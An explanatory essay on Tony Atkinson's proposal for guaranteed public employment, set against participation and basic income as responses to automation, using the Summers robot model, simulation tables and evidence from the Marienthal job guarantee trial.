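# Tony Atkinson's proposal for guaranteed public employment, and the debate over job guarantees and basic income as answers to automation

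## What did Atkinson propose, and why did automation matter to his case?

Sir Tony Atkinson (1944–2017) was a British economist who studied poverty and the distribution of income for about fifty years. The Atkinson index, one of the standard measures of inequality, is named after him. His 2015 book, *Inequality: What Can Be Done?*, contains fifteen policy proposals, most of them worked out for Britain. The third is that the government should offer a paid public job to anyone who looks for one. Kanbur (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and What Can Be Done About Inequality*, counted it among the book's radical proposals because it tries to change what people earn before taxes and benefits.

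Atkinson proposed "guaranteed public employment", more generally known as a job guarantee, which promises a publicly funded job to everyone who wants one. Some economists call a government in that role the "employer of last resort". The usual rival is a basic income, a regular cash payment to every adult with no means test and no duty to work. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) points out that if progressive income taxes fund a basic income, only people with low market incomes gain overall.

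The minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay the law allows. A living wage is an hourly rate based on what a household needs to live on, and it is usually higher. For Britain in 2014, Atkinson, Leventi and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing poverty and inequality through tax-benefit reform and the minimum wage*, put the adult minimum wage at £6.31 an hour and the living wage at £7.85, or £9.15 in London. Outside London, someone working 35 hours a week all year would earn roughly £11,500 on the minimum wage and £14,300 on the living wage.

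### The wording in 2014 and 2015

In Proposal 3 of *The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality'*, Atkinson says the government should adopt "an explicit target for preventing and reducing unemployment" and back it by "offering guaranteed public employment at the minimum wage to those who seek it".

Atkinson cared about the unemployment target. In *Egyenlőtlenség*, the Hungarian version of an interview for the journal Social Europe, Meyer (2016) asked him about jobs and technology. Atkinson recalled that unemployment had been under 1 per cent in his student days and that people had thought 2 per cent terrible. He wanted policymakers to pursue full employment alongside low inflation, and he contrasted the US central bank, whose remit includes employment, with the European Central Bank, whose goals are narrower. Yee (2015), in *Inequality*, a review of his book, quotes its argument that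 the aim should be "minimising involuntary unemployment" rather than maximising the number of people in work. Many people now combine part-time jobs, temporary jobs and self-employment, and the headline unemployment rate does not count people who work ten hours a week but want thirty.

Atkinson's offer had looked more generous a year earlier. In *After Piketty?*, a response to Thomas Piketty's bestseller on wealth, Atkinson (2014) proposed "guaranteed employment at the living wage to everyone who seeks it". A guaranteed job at the minimum wage would have paid about a fifth less at 2014 rates, and nearly a third less in London.

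The guaranteed jobs in Proposal 3 would pay a living wage if the government also enacted Proposal 4, which calls for "a statutory minimum wage set at a living wage". At least one review, *Anthony B. Atkinson, Inequality* (2015), takes the two proposals together and describes the jobs as paying the living wage. Under Proposal 3 alone, they would pay whatever the minimum wage happened to be. In *So What Can We Do About Inequality?*, Atkinson told Parramore that he saw grounds for hope in the Conservative government's announcement of its own "living wage" soon after the book came out.

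### Why taxes and benefits were not enough

Atkinson's case starts with arithmetic about redistribution. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income and 100 per cent when one person has everything. Atkinson (2015), in *Can we reduce income inequality in OECD countries?*, imagines a system that taxes all income at one rate and pays everyone the same benefit. Suppose the Gini for income before tax is 50 per cent, and average income after tax and benefits is 80 per cent of average income before them. Each percentage point added to the tax rate then lowers the Gini for final income by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, percentage points, so a five-point increase in the tax rate lowers the Gini by about three points.

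Britain's Gini coefficient rose by ten points between 1978 and 1990. Undoing that rise through tax alone would take sixteen points on everyone's tax rate (10 divided by 0.625). An interviewer for Prospect put a figure of the same size to Atkinson from his book, a 16 per cent rise in income tax to return to the inequality of the mid-1960s. Atkinson answered that tax-and-spend would run into political trouble and was in any case "not going to be the answer". He did want higher taxes, including a top income tax rate of 65 per cent, but he thought they could achieve only part of the reduction in inequality, and that market incomes had to become more equal too.

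The usual way to raise the market incomes of poor households is to get more of their members into work. Atkinson thought European governments had relied too heavily on this. In a 2014 article, he cited an estimate that as many as a quarter to a third of working-age Europeans in poverty already had a job. In his slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics (Atkinson 2015, in *Inequality*), he wrote that a job gives a 50 per cent chance of escaping poverty. He concluded that pay also had to be high enough, which led him to the living wage.

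Atkinson's later work weakens this step somewhat. He and his co-authors simulated the tax, benefit and wage proposals on British household data, and found that raising the minimum wage to the living wage reduced poverty and inequality only modestly more than the tax and benefit changes alone. Many low-paid workers live in households that are not especially poor, and those in poor households lose means-tested benefits as their pay rises. However, the simulation held employment fixed and left out the job guarantee, so it cannot show what happens when someone without a job gets one at the living wage, which is when a guarantee ought to raise household income most.

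Atkinson expected critics to say that "insistence on a living wage would speed the replacement of workers by robots". In his next sentence, he introduced guaranteed public employment as an "under-pinning". If the wage floor puts some people out of work, the state employs them at that wage.

He only half accepted the criticism. He argued that supply and demand often set only upper and lower limits on pay, and that bargaining and social norms determine where it falls between them. A match between a firm and a worker creates a surplus for them to divide, and a higher wage can come out of the firm's share without destroying the job. He quoted a former head of Shell who said he would have run the company no worse on half the pay and no better on double. If Atkinson was right, a living wage would destroy fewer jobs than the critics feared, and fewer people would need the guarantee. It would still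 offer work to people who lost their jobs if he was wrong.

He cited as a precedent the Humphrey-Hawkins Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act, passed by the US Congress in 1978, which allowed the federal government to create a "reservoir of public employment". His slides for a talk in Stockholm (Atkinson, 2015) also include the Act in a list of respectable supporters for proposals that an audience might think "off-the-wall". The Act is a precedent for the idea more than for the practice, because it permitted the government to hire people without making a standing offer of work to any citizen who wanted it.

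In 2014, Atkinson answered the objection about cost by comparing a job guarantee with the bank rescues. A guarantee, he wrote, might strike many people as no more outlandish or irresponsible than the policy that financial institutions are "too big to fail". The comparison answers someone who thinks the state can never take on such an open-ended commitment, because it already has. But it doesn't show how large the commitment to a job guarantee would be. Unlike bank rescues, which come in crises, a guarantee has a wage bill every year.

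### The robot model

The worry about robots rests on a small change to standard growth theory. In Robert Solow's model, national output (Y) depends on capital (K) and labour (L), so Y = F(K, L). More capital per worker makes each worker more productive, so wages rise, while the return on capital falls as capital becomes plentiful. Acemoglu (2024) states the general result that, with competitive markets for labour and capital and constant returns to scale, more capital always means higher wages.

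The economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, proposed a variant in a 2013 lecture, and Atkinson took it up. Capital now has two uses:

Y = F(K1, AL + BK2)

K1 is ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools that people work with. K2 is capital that does the work of people, which Atkinson calls robots. A measures how much work one person does, and B how much one unit of robot capital does. Because the model adds the two kinds of work, an employer cares only about which is cheaper. If w is the wage and r is the annual return that a unit of capital must earn, a unit of work costs w/A from a person and r/B from a robot. People are cheaper while w/r is below A/B. Growth raises w/r, as in the Solow model, until it reaches A/B. Then firms start buying robots and the ratio stops rising.

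Suppose, for illustration, that A/B is 20, so one worker does as much as 20 units of robot capital, and that a unit of capital costs £1,000 a year. Robots are then cheaper than any worker paid more than £20,000 a year. Suppose also that before robots arrive labour gets two-thirds of output, a typical textbook value. Firms begin to use robots when there are 10 units of capital per worker. Output per worker is then £30,000, of which £20,000 goes to wages and £10,000 to the owners of capital. If capital per worker grows to 20 units, output per worker rises to £40,000, but the wage stays at £20,000, so labour's share falls to a half. At 40 units, output per worker is £60,000, the wage is still £20,000, and labour's share is a third.

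In general, once robots are in use, the ratio of labour's share to capital's share is A/B divided by K/L. This ratio falls as capital per worker rises, however easily ordinary capital and labour substitute for each other. Piketty's explanation for the rising share of capital required that substitution to be easy. Atkinson's version doesn't need this assumption, and it also accounts for growth that doesn't raise wages, which Piketty's left out.

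Now suppose robots improve, so that B doubles and A/B falls to 10. If capital still costs £1,000 a unit, the ceiling on wages falls from £20,000 to £10,000. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because better robots make capital more valuable and so raise its return. At £1,200 a unit, the ceiling would be £12,000. This fits the effects that *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* lists for Summers's change: output rises, wages fall and returns to capital rise.

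In Britain, a full-time job pays £14,300 at the living wage, compared with £11,500 at the old minimum. Both jobs are safe if the ceiling above which a robot is cheaper is £20,000, and neither is safe if it is £10,000. The critics' argument applies when the ceiling falls between the two wages. If it is £13,000, a minimum-wage job survives, but raising the legal minimum to the living wage makes a robot cheaper.

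The model is very crude because it has one kind of worker and one ratio, A/B, so a wage floor even slightly above the ceiling leaves firms no reason to hire anybody. In a real economy the ratio differs from task to task, and a higher floor would eliminate some jobs but not others. Atkinson also did not estimate A or B for any country. The model shows how a wage floor can eliminate jobs when automation is cheap, but not how many jobs have a ceiling close to the floor.

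### What a guarantee changes, and what it leaves alone

In this model, the one benefit of a job guarantee is that the state hires people whom firms will not employ at the legal wage floor, and pays them that wage, whatever a robot costs. The guarantee does not change A, B, or any private firm's reason to automate, and it does not restore labour's share of private output. Since the gains from growth are going to the owners of capital, the money for public wages has to come increasingly from them. In his 2014 article, Atkinson looks to heavier taxes on capital income and inheritance for new revenue.

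In the interview with Meyer, Atkinson also said that decent public jobs would make it harder for private employers to keep very bad, badly paid jobs going. People in those jobs would benefit if employers improved them, but in the Summers model some employers would buy robots instead.

In Proposal 1, Atkinson addressed A/B directly by asking policymakers to encourage innovation that makes workers more employable and that emphasises "the human dimension of service provision". He had been writing about the direction of technical progress since a 1969 paper with Joseph Stiglitz, and he did not accept that B rises by itself. Somebody decides to invest in robots when the same money could have gone into raising A, the productivity of workers. He suspected that firms left to themselves favour robots partly because robots don't strike. Governments can influence these decisions because they fund much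 of the underlying research.

Atkinson complained to Meyer that public money was helping to develop driverless cars, whose makers had said openly that consumer demand played no part in their plans. He would have preferred the money to fund a kitchen that cooks breakfast for old people at the press of a button. Such a kitchen would let them live at home for longer, where they would need human carers for everything else, so it would add to the demand for labour.

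Atkinson's argument about human contact also fits the model. His example was meals on wheels, the service that takes hot food to housebound people. A drone might well deliver the meal more cheaply, but for many old people the visit is an essential part of the service. A depends on what the buyer is paying for. If a council pays only for delivered meals, a person has a low A. If it values the visit as much as the food, A doubles, and the ceiling in the example above rises from £10,000 back to £20,000. Atkinson told Prospect that a government commissioning services could specify that a person must provide them. It follows that when budget cuts remove the human part of a public service, they also move income from workers to capital.

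This suggests that public services could be a good place for guaranteed jobs, although Atkinson made the point about public employment in general. The argument depends on somebody being willing to pay for human contact. Atkinson was also thinking about the machines of his day, and those in his examples deliver, drive and cook but don't hold conversations.

Atkinson tied the job guarantee to automation more closely in some places than in others. In 2014 he gave automation as the reason for the guarantee. In his paper on OECD countries, published in early 2015, he went through the same Summers argument but concluded that what matters is who owns the robots, and that the state might hold productive capital and share out the profits. The short list of measures at the end of that paper does not include guaranteed jobs. By 2016 he had linked the two again. Meyer asked him whether a basic income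 could stand in for jobs that technology removes, and Atkinson replied that work gives people self-respect and a place in society as well as money, so full employment had to remain the goal and the state should guarantee jobs. This last reason doesn't depend on the robot model, since it would apply to unemployment from any cause.

### What he left open

Neither the wording of Proposal 3 nor the 2014 article says how many hours a guaranteed job would involve, or whether someone with a part-time job could use the guarantee to top up their hours. They set no limit on how long a person could stay, and they don't say who would run the jobs or what would happen to a worker who turned up and did nothing. Proposal 3 also gives no figure for its target. The 2014 article's only sentence on administration says the scheme would need substantial investment in training and "imaginative personnel policies".

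A job guarantee for "everyone who seeks it" still needs some rule about residence and age. Atkinson raised a similar problem with basic income. He insisted that nobody can pay "everyone" without first deciding who that is, and that restricting the payment to citizens would probably break European Union law. This was one of his reasons for preferring a participation income, which goes to people who contribute through work, study, care or volunteering.

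The 2014 article gives no detailed costings. In the 2015 book, the tax and benefit package was meant to leave a surplus of £2.5 billion a year. According to Atkinson and colleagues, that money had to help pay for the job guarantee, a capital grant to every young adult and more overseas aid. If all of it had gone on wages for guaranteed jobs, with nothing for supervisors or equipment, it would have covered about 175,000 full-time jobs at the living wage outside London, before counting any savings on benefits. The UK had more than one and a half million unemployed people in 2015.

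## How does the job guarantee fit with his participation income?

Atkinson (1996), in *The Case for a Participation Income*, proposed a regular payment to every adult who contributes to society, whatever their income and whoever they live with. The idea grew out of his dislike of means-tested benefits, which go only to people with low enough incomes. In the article, reprinted in *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), he objects that these benefits fall as earnings rise, so claimants keep little of what they earn. Officials test the whole family's income, so the family also loses benefit when a claimant's partner works. Many people never claim, and families took up only about two-thirds of the money available from family credit, a benefit for low-paid parents.

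Atkinson liked basic income because it avoids these problems, but he didn't want it to replace social insurance, the benefits that people earn through contributions while working. He also noticed that basic income had supporters in every party, yet no government had come close to introducing it. He concluded that its supporters would have to compromise. He insisted on paying individuals without a means test, so he accepted a different condition on the payments.

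His condition covered employees and the self-employed, people off work through sickness, disabled people who could not work, unemployed people available for work, and everyone over the minimum retirement age. It also covered carers for children or for elderly or disabled dependants, students on approved courses, and volunteers doing approved work. A few hours of paid work would help an unemployed person qualify, whereas under the existing rules it could make them lose their benefit.

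Most of the money would come from abolishing the personal tax allowance, the amount people can earn before they pay income tax. The allowance is worth most to people in high tax bands and nothing to people with no taxable income. In 2014 the British allowance was £10,000, which saved £2,000 a year for someone paying tax at 20 per cent and £4,000 for someone paying at 40 per cent. A participation income would give the same sum to both, and to a carer with no earnings.

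The payments Atkinson considered in 1996 were small. On 1992 figures, his reform would have paid adults £18.25 a week at no net cost and taken half a million people off means-tested benefits. With a basic tax rate of 35 per cent instead of 25, and a higher rate of 50 per cent, it would have paid £37 to £39 a week and taken more than 2.25 million people off those benefits. He thought even the higher payment was too little without better social insurance.

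By 2014 he was also defending the condition as a better test than citizenship, for reasons beyond European law. Atkinson objected that governments do not tax people according to citizenship, and that the existing rules on who could claim benefits had already caused political trouble. He preferred an open agreement about what it means to take part in a society. This is a good argument against citizenship but a weaker one for participation, because requiring some years of residence would meet most of his objections without anybody checking how people spend their time.

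### What connects the two policies

Atkinson said very little about how a participation income and a job guarantee would work together. In 2014 he wrote that some of his proposals had "evident connections", and gave the living wage, the jobs guarantee and the participation income as an example, but he did not explain how they were connected.

In Atkinson's 2015 list of proposals, the job guarantee does not depend on the participation income. He offers Proposal 14, a restored system of social insurance, as an alternative to the participation income, which is Proposal 13, and a government could adopt the guarantee with either. In his slides for a conference that September, he puts the two under "EITHER" and "OR" and covers guaranteed public employment in a different part of the talk, with wages.

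What follows is inference. A guaranteed job gives a willing jobseeker a sure way to qualify for a participation income. Active job search would already qualify them, but the job adds a wage and a payroll record, which is much harder to dispute than a claim to have been looking for work. The participation income reaches people whom a job offer does not help, such as those who already work unpaid at home.

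### Three people

For Britain in 2014, Atkinson and colleagues set the participation income at £75 a week, or £3,902 a year. They put full-time pay at the minimum wage, for a 40-hour week, at £13,125 a year, and the table assumes the guaranteed job pays the same. It shows what three adults with no other income would each receive in a year after income tax and national insurance contributions, leaving out all existing benefits.

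| | Guarantee alone | Participation income alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time carer | £0 | £3,902 | £3,902 |
| Jobseeker who takes a public job if there is one | £11,325 | £3,902 | £11,773 |
| Someone who does neither | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The job guarantee helps a carer only if she gives up some of her caring to take a job. The participation income would pay her even if her partner earns well, but she would gain much less if she lives on means-tested benefits, because officials would count the payment as income and reduce those benefits.

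The job matters far more to the jobseeker than the participation income does. The participation income pays her £3,902 on top of her wage, but she also has to pay tax and contributions from the first pound she earns. This takes back roughly £3,450, leaving her only about £450 better off.

The participation income doesn't weaken an unemployed person's reason to take the guaranteed job. Under the 2014 rules, someone on unemployment insurance received about £3,771 a year and lost all of it on starting work, so a full-time minimum-wage job left them £7,554 better off. With a participation income, the same job leaves them £7,871 better off, because they keep the payment when they start work.

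The person who does neither receives no payment and could end up worse off than before. If he had £10,000 a year in rent from a property, he would have paid no income tax on it in 2014, because the personal allowance covered it all. Under the participation income package he would pay 30 per cent tax on it, or £3,000.

A claimant could say that he is looking for work, and officials would have trouble proving otherwise. A job guarantee would let them offer him a public job and stop his payment if he refused. Atkinson did not propose this, but a government that ran both policies would have to decide whether to do it. If it did, anyone without care duties or a course to attend would face something close to workfare, in which people must work for their benefits.

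### What the simulation found

Atkinson and colleagues estimated the effects of the participation income with EUROMOD, a computer model that applies tax and benefit rules to survey data, here from about 25,000 UK households. Besides the £75 a week for adults, their package raised Child Benefit from £20.50 to £89.15 a week for a first child, and from £13.55 to £52.50 for each other child. To pay for this, it abolished the personal allowance and set income tax rates from 30 to 65 per cent. They compared it with a package that had the same Child Benefit rates but spent the rest of the money on higher social insurance benefits.

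| | 2014 system | Participation income package | Social insurance package |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in poverty | 15.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Children in poverty | 16.1% | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 31.9% | 26.2% | 28.9% |
| Households losing 5% or more of their income | – | 21% | 10% |

Poverty here means a household income below 60 per cent of the median. Much of the improvement under both packages comes from Child Benefit and higher taxes, so the gap between them, nearly three percentage points for both poverty and the Gini, is a better guide to what the participation income adds. Even this gap somewhat overstates the payment's effect, because all the tax rates except the top one are five points higher in the participation income package.

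Older people fare badly under the participation income. A full state pension is worth more than £75 a week, so pensioners who receive one get no extra payment but still lose their tax allowance. Among households with someone aged 65 or over, 38 per cent lose at least 5 per cent of their income, compared with 2 per cent under the social insurance package.

A government could combine guaranteed jobs with either the participation income package or the social insurance package, but the participation income gives people more reason to take the jobs. In 2014, British workers lost on average 51 per cent of their earnings to taxes and forgone benefits, compared with not working at all. The participation income package would cut this to 45 per cent, while the social insurance package would raise it to 63 per cent because it pays people more when they are unemployed. The drawback of the participation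 income is that workers would keep less of any further earnings, as the average loss on an extra pound would rise from 36p to 48p. Someone moving from a guaranteed job to a slightly better-paid one might notice little difference.

Atkinson and colleagues had no data on who would meet the participation condition, so they assumed everybody would. The Citizen's Income Trust, a British group that studies and promotes basic income, pointed out that the researchers had in effect modelled an unconditional payment. The package Atkinson and colleagues modelled also uses all the money it raises, leaving nothing for guaranteed jobs. Keeping back the £2.5 billion surplus planned in Atkinson's book would cost each of about 50 million adults roughly £1 a week.

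### Can anyone administer the condition?

De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, tried to write Atkinson's condition as a rule. A rule requiring ten hours a week of listed activities is clear, but it could exclude someone caring for a neighbour, and people would set up charities and courses to exploit it. A rule requiring "an appropriate socially valued activity" would include the carer, but each official would have to decide what society values. A long table of approved activities might be accurate, but neither claimants nor staff would know what it covered.

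Checking who meets the participation condition is another problem. Employers and universities keep records of who works or studies there, but nobody keeps a record of care in the home. Officials would have to inspect homes or take people's word for it.

De Wispelaere and Stirton concluded that a government cannot combine a broad definition of participation, a condition that is actually enforced, and cheap, unintrusive administration. If it enforces a broad condition strictly, it needs inspectors and penalties. If it counts only what is easy to check, mostly jobs and courses, it has workfare. If it keeps the condition broad and hardly checks, it effectively has a basic income. They expected supporters of participation income, who agree while the details are vague, to split over which of these outcomes to accept.

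Atkinson accepted in 2014 that somebody would have to validate unpaid activities, but replied that a modern social insurance system needs the administrative machinery for this anyway. This is only partly convincing, because social insurance checks people when they claim, whereas a participation income would have to keep track of nearly every adult. A job guarantee would help with jobseekers, who could show a payslip, but it would not make care or volunteering easier to check.

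Basic income supporters ask whether the condition is worth the trouble. The Citizen's Income Trust cites an estimate by Malcolm Torry, in his 2016 book *The Feasibility of Citizen's Income*, that Atkinson's criteria would exclude only 1.2 per cent of the UK population. Atkinson's own figures from 1996 imply that about 3 per cent of adults were outside the scheme, since he calculated that the payment would drop from £18.25 to £17.75 a week if they all changed their behaviour to qualify. The list of criteria he used for that calculation did not mention students or volunteers, which may explain some of the difference.

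If Torry is right, the condition would exclude about 780,000 people. At £75 a week, that would save about £3 billion a year, or around £60 for each adult in the country, and the condition would lose money if checking whether people meet it cost more than that. A review of Atkinson's book published by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, concluded that paying everyone would be easier and cheaper.

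Torry's figure also holds only if everyone who meets the condition can prove it. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite evidence from the main American cash welfare programme for poor families, where most penalties were for missing an appointment or filling in a form wrongly, and some families lost their whole grant. A participation income could easily exclude more than 1.2 per cent of people in this way, including many it was supposed to help.

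The best defence of the condition is that it might get useful work done. Pérez‐Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, argued that people on a participation income would do more to meet neglected social needs than people on a basic income would do voluntarily, because the payment gives them a reason to. But if Torry is right that nearly 99 per cent of people would qualify through what they already do, the condition gives hardly anyone a reason to do something new. To steer people into neglected work, a government would have to stop counting some of the activities on Atkinson's list. A job guarantee is more direct, since the government can choose the work and hire people to do it.

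### Later combinations of a job and an income

FitzRoy and Jin (2018), in *Basic Income and a Public Job Offer*, kept Atkinson's pairing of guaranteed work with an income payment but dropped the participation condition, because they doubted that anyone could define or enforce it. They argued that a basic income alone leaves unemployed people without the satisfaction of a job, and that a job guarantee alone does not provide for unpaid carers, the self-employed and people who cannot work.

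Their British example combines a basic income of £6,000 a year with a full-time public job paying £12,000. The job pays about £6.75 an hour, less than the legal minimum of about £9 they expected for 2020, at which the same hours would earn £16,000. They tax all income, including the basic income, at a third. This leaves the public worker with £12,000, above their poverty line of £10,080 for a single adult. A minimum-wage worker keeps about £14,650, which gives people a reason to prefer an ordinary job. A couple with two young children and no work would get £14,000 from the basic income, £7,000 below their poverty line of £21,000. One full-time public job would add £8,000 and lift them just above it.

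FitzRoy and Jin call this a job offer, because local authorities must be able to suspend people who don't do the work. Anyone who is suspended or turns the job down still has the basic income, so officials can't use the job to test whether somebody deserves an income.

FitzRoy and Jin propose a low wage for guaranteed jobs, which differs sharply from Atkinson's proposal that they pay a living wage. They also suggest that a job guarantee and a basic income could together replace minimum wage law. Public workers would then depend on the basic income to make up for low pay, and would be in serious difficulty if a later government cut it.

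They estimate that employing 1.5 million full-time public workers would cost £12 billion a year in wages after tax, and say their reform would leave nearly £40 billion to cover this. But their own figures give a surplus of £27 billion to £37 billion, which also has to pay for housing and incapacity benefits.

The Australian economist John Quiggin stayed closer to Atkinson. Blogging as John Q (2018), he argued in *GMI + JG = paid work as a choice for all* that a guaranteed income should let people live decently without paid work, and that a job guarantee should make paid work available to everyone who wants it, so that working becomes a real choice. He thought Atkinson's participation income was the best form of guaranteed income for the medium term because it fits the widely held view that people should give something back. He also recommended FitzRoy and Jin's article, although the income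 they propose doesn't require people to contribute.

Quiggin's version needs a much larger payment than the participation income of £75 a week that Atkinson and colleagues modelled. FitzRoy and Jin's poverty line for a single adult comes to about £194 a week.

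## Would guaranteed public jobs work in practice?

The economists who have worked out job guarantees in most detail, including Warren Mosler, Bill Mitchell and Randall Wray, wanted them to steady prices as well as end unemployment. They call their design a "buffer stock". Kriesler, Halevi and Setterfield (2020), in *Political Aspects of 'Buffer Stock' Employment*, explain the term by comparing workers with a stock of goods. The government buys up surplus labour at a fixed wage when firms lay people off and releases it when firms want workers again.

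The fixed wage is supposed to restrain prices. In a boom, a firm can hire people out of the programme for slightly more than the public wage, so it has less reason to bid workers away from other firms. Public spending falls as people leave the programme and rises again in the next slump. The fixed wage can restrain prices only if the government doesn't raise it whenever private wages go up. Supporters argue that a pool of people in work would hold down inflation with much less harm than a pool of unemployed people does now.

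Atkinson's guarantee was one of fifteen measures against inequality, and its wage would follow the legal minimum. Some supporters of the buffer stock have since moved closer to him. In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva (2026) still values the stabilising effect but no longer thinks it is enough. She wants a permanent programme that rebuilds public services and sets a standard for pay, hours and benefits. She has dropped her earlier view that the programme should be as small as possible.

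### Would it take workers from private employers?

Michael Cameron, who teaches economics in New Zealand, doubted that Atkinson had fully worked through the incentives. In *Book Review* (2017), he pointed out that employers already struggle to attract unemployed people to minimum-wage jobs, such as caring for the elderly. Guaranteed jobs at the same wage would need some other attraction, such as lighter work or hours that suit parents. But this would also appeal to people already in minimum-wage jobs, some of whom might leave for the public ones.

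How much private employment a job guarantee would destroy depends partly on how hard employers already have to compete for staff. Basu, Chau and Kanbur (2006) model this in *A Theory of Employment Guarantees*. Every worker produces the same value, a, and earns a wage, w. Taking a job also costs the worker tx, where t is the same for all jobs of one kind and x varies from person to person. People choose the job that leaves them with the most after this cost. If many firms compete, they bid the wage up to a. A firm with little competition pays less and employs fewer people, because to attract one more worker it would have to raise everybody's pay.

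The government's job offer has its own wage and access cost. Suppose a town has one firm and 100 potential workers, who would each produce £16 an hour. The cost of taking the firm's job is spread evenly across these workers, from nothing to £20 an hour. The firm makes the most profit by paying £8 an hour and employing 40 people, whereas competing firms would pay £16 and employ 80. The table shows the effect of a public offer, assuming people stay with the firm when the two jobs are equally good.

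| Public offer | Wage at the firm | Jobs at the firm | Public jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £8 | 40 | 0 |
| £12, same access cost | £12 | 60 | 0 |
| £12, double the access cost | £11 | 50 | 5 |
| £12, half the access cost | £14 | 20 | 80 |
| £18, same access cost | – | 0 | 90 |

With the same access cost, a public job offer of £12 an hour forces the firm to pay £12. The firm still makes £4 an hour on each worker, so it hires everyone who will come, and the government pays nobody. If the public job is harder to get, the firm can keep most of its workers for £11. If it is easier to get, the firm has to pay £14 to keep even 20 people. If the public job pays £18, the firm can't match it.

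Basu and colleagues show that private employment can rise and then fall as the public wage goes up or the public jobs become easier to get. Where employers already compete fully, a guarantee can never increase private employment. They conclude that a government that only wants to make employers compete should set the wage just high enough to do so. They say a government that wants more jobs than a competitive market would provide should keep the wage as low as it can and make the public jobs easier to get, because this displaces the fewest private jobs.

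British firms already have to pay the legal minimum, so a guaranteed job at that wage would compete with theirs on hours, location and how pleasant the work is. In the model, such advantages work much like a lower access cost, so Cameron's worry resembles the case where the firm keeps only 20 workers. Tcherneva would welcome much of this pressure. Her example is an Uber driver who could instead run a local meals-on-wheels service, with regular hours and full benefits. The driver would benefit, but a care home on a fixed council budget may be unable to improve what it offers staff, and its residents would suffer if those staff left.

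### The trial in Marienthal

The best evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town that includes Marienthal, the site of a famous study of mass unemployment in the 1930s. From October 2020 to March 2024 the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

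Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. They could then take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise, which did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare. Pay was at least the minimum in the collective agreement for the occupation, around €1,500 a month in 2020. Only the training was compulsory, but nobody who was offered a job refused it. Of the 112 people eligible over the whole period, 80 found work, 45 of them at the social enterprise.

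Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months earlier. They compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns, fixing the weights in advance. They also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

In February 2021, people who had started early had an average income of €1,280 a month, against €888 for those still waiting. They also reported more social recognition and less financial strain, but no clear change in physical health. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1 per cent of the working-age population. None of the 25 comparison towns had as large a fall.

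The evidence on crowding out is weaker. If every guaranteed job had destroyed an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from 3 to 4.5 per cent. Kasy and Lehner calculated that they would have detected a rise of that size, and they found no systematic increase. This makes one-for-one displacement unlikely, but they could easily have missed a loss of one ordinary job for every three or four guaranteed ones. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point relative to the weighted average, but the town ranked only around the 30th percentile among the comparison towns, so chance could explain the fall. The figures also cover the wider area, and about half of its long-term unemployed lived outside the town and could not take part.

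The trial didn't test Cameron's objection, because a shop worker in Gramatneusiedl who wanted a job at the social enterprise would have had to spend nine months unemployed first. As Atkinson worded his proposal, anyone who sought a guaranteed job could have one, and he mentioned no waiting period.

The cost estimates have become less favourable. The 2025 draft reported that participants' extra income matched the extra public spending. In a later brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner put the net cost at about €220 per participant a month and the rise in income at €153. The published version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* gives a cost of €237. On the brief's figures, each extra euro of income cost the public about €1.44, so the case for the programme depends on how much people value its social benefits.

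### Useful work, and the way back to ordinary jobs

Britain tried a limited guarantee for young people after the financial crisis. *Job Guarantee* (Gregg, 2009) describes the plan as it began, when everyone aged 18 to 24 who reached ten months on unemployment benefit would get six months of work or training. Most of the jobs were to come from the Future Jobs Fund, under which employers and charities bid to provide part-time placements. The jobs paid the minimum wage, which the government covered in full. Bidders had to show that a placement would improve the young person's prospects.

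Gregg took seriously two complaints about earlier schemes. One was that they had produced little of value, partly because their designers wanted to avoid crowding out other jobs. The other was that participants stopped looking for ordinary work while taking part, which economists call a "lock-in" effect. He cited research by Barbara Sianesi, who found that every programme she studied at first reduced participants' chances of employment. An expert panel from eleven countries was more positive about schemes for people with the worst prospects, and thought public jobs might be the only way to help many of them.

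Combining work with help in finding a job seems to reduce lock-in. The New Deal for Young People, which Britain introduced in the late 1990s, began with four months of supported job search and then required a placement, training or education. Researchers compared people just under the age limit of 25 with people just over it, and found that the New Deal raised the share of people moving into work by five percentage points, or about a fifth. They could not tell how much of this increase came from the job search, the placements or the threat of compulsion.

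The Future Jobs Fund resembles these schemes more than it resembles Atkinson's proposal. It offered six months of part-time work as a step towards something else, so its effect on a 20-year-old's later career would be weak evidence about a 50-year-old who stays in a guaranteed job until retirement, or about crowding out by a programme open to all ages.

Marienthal is more relevant to lock-in because the jobs could last three years. The participants Kasy and Lehner followed worked an average of 771 days, against 216 for similar people in the comparison towns. They spent 198 days in unsubsidised jobs, against 169. That is only about a month more over the three and a half years of the trial, but lock-in would have reduced unsubsidised work. The guarantee also didn't seem to discourage people from looking for work before they became eligible. In their first nine months of unemployment, people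 in Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than people in the comparison towns.

The complaint about low-value work is harder to answer, because rules that protect existing jobs restrict what guaranteed workers can do. MMTUK's *A Counter-Inflationary Job Guarantee for the United Kingdom* (2026) contains such a rule. MMTUK is a British group that promotes modern monetary theory, a school of economics closely associated with the buffer stock. Its plan would limit guaranteed workers to "non-essential" public work, which nobody's immediate health or safety depends on. This might well rule out delivering hot meals to housebound people, though it would allow friendly visits.

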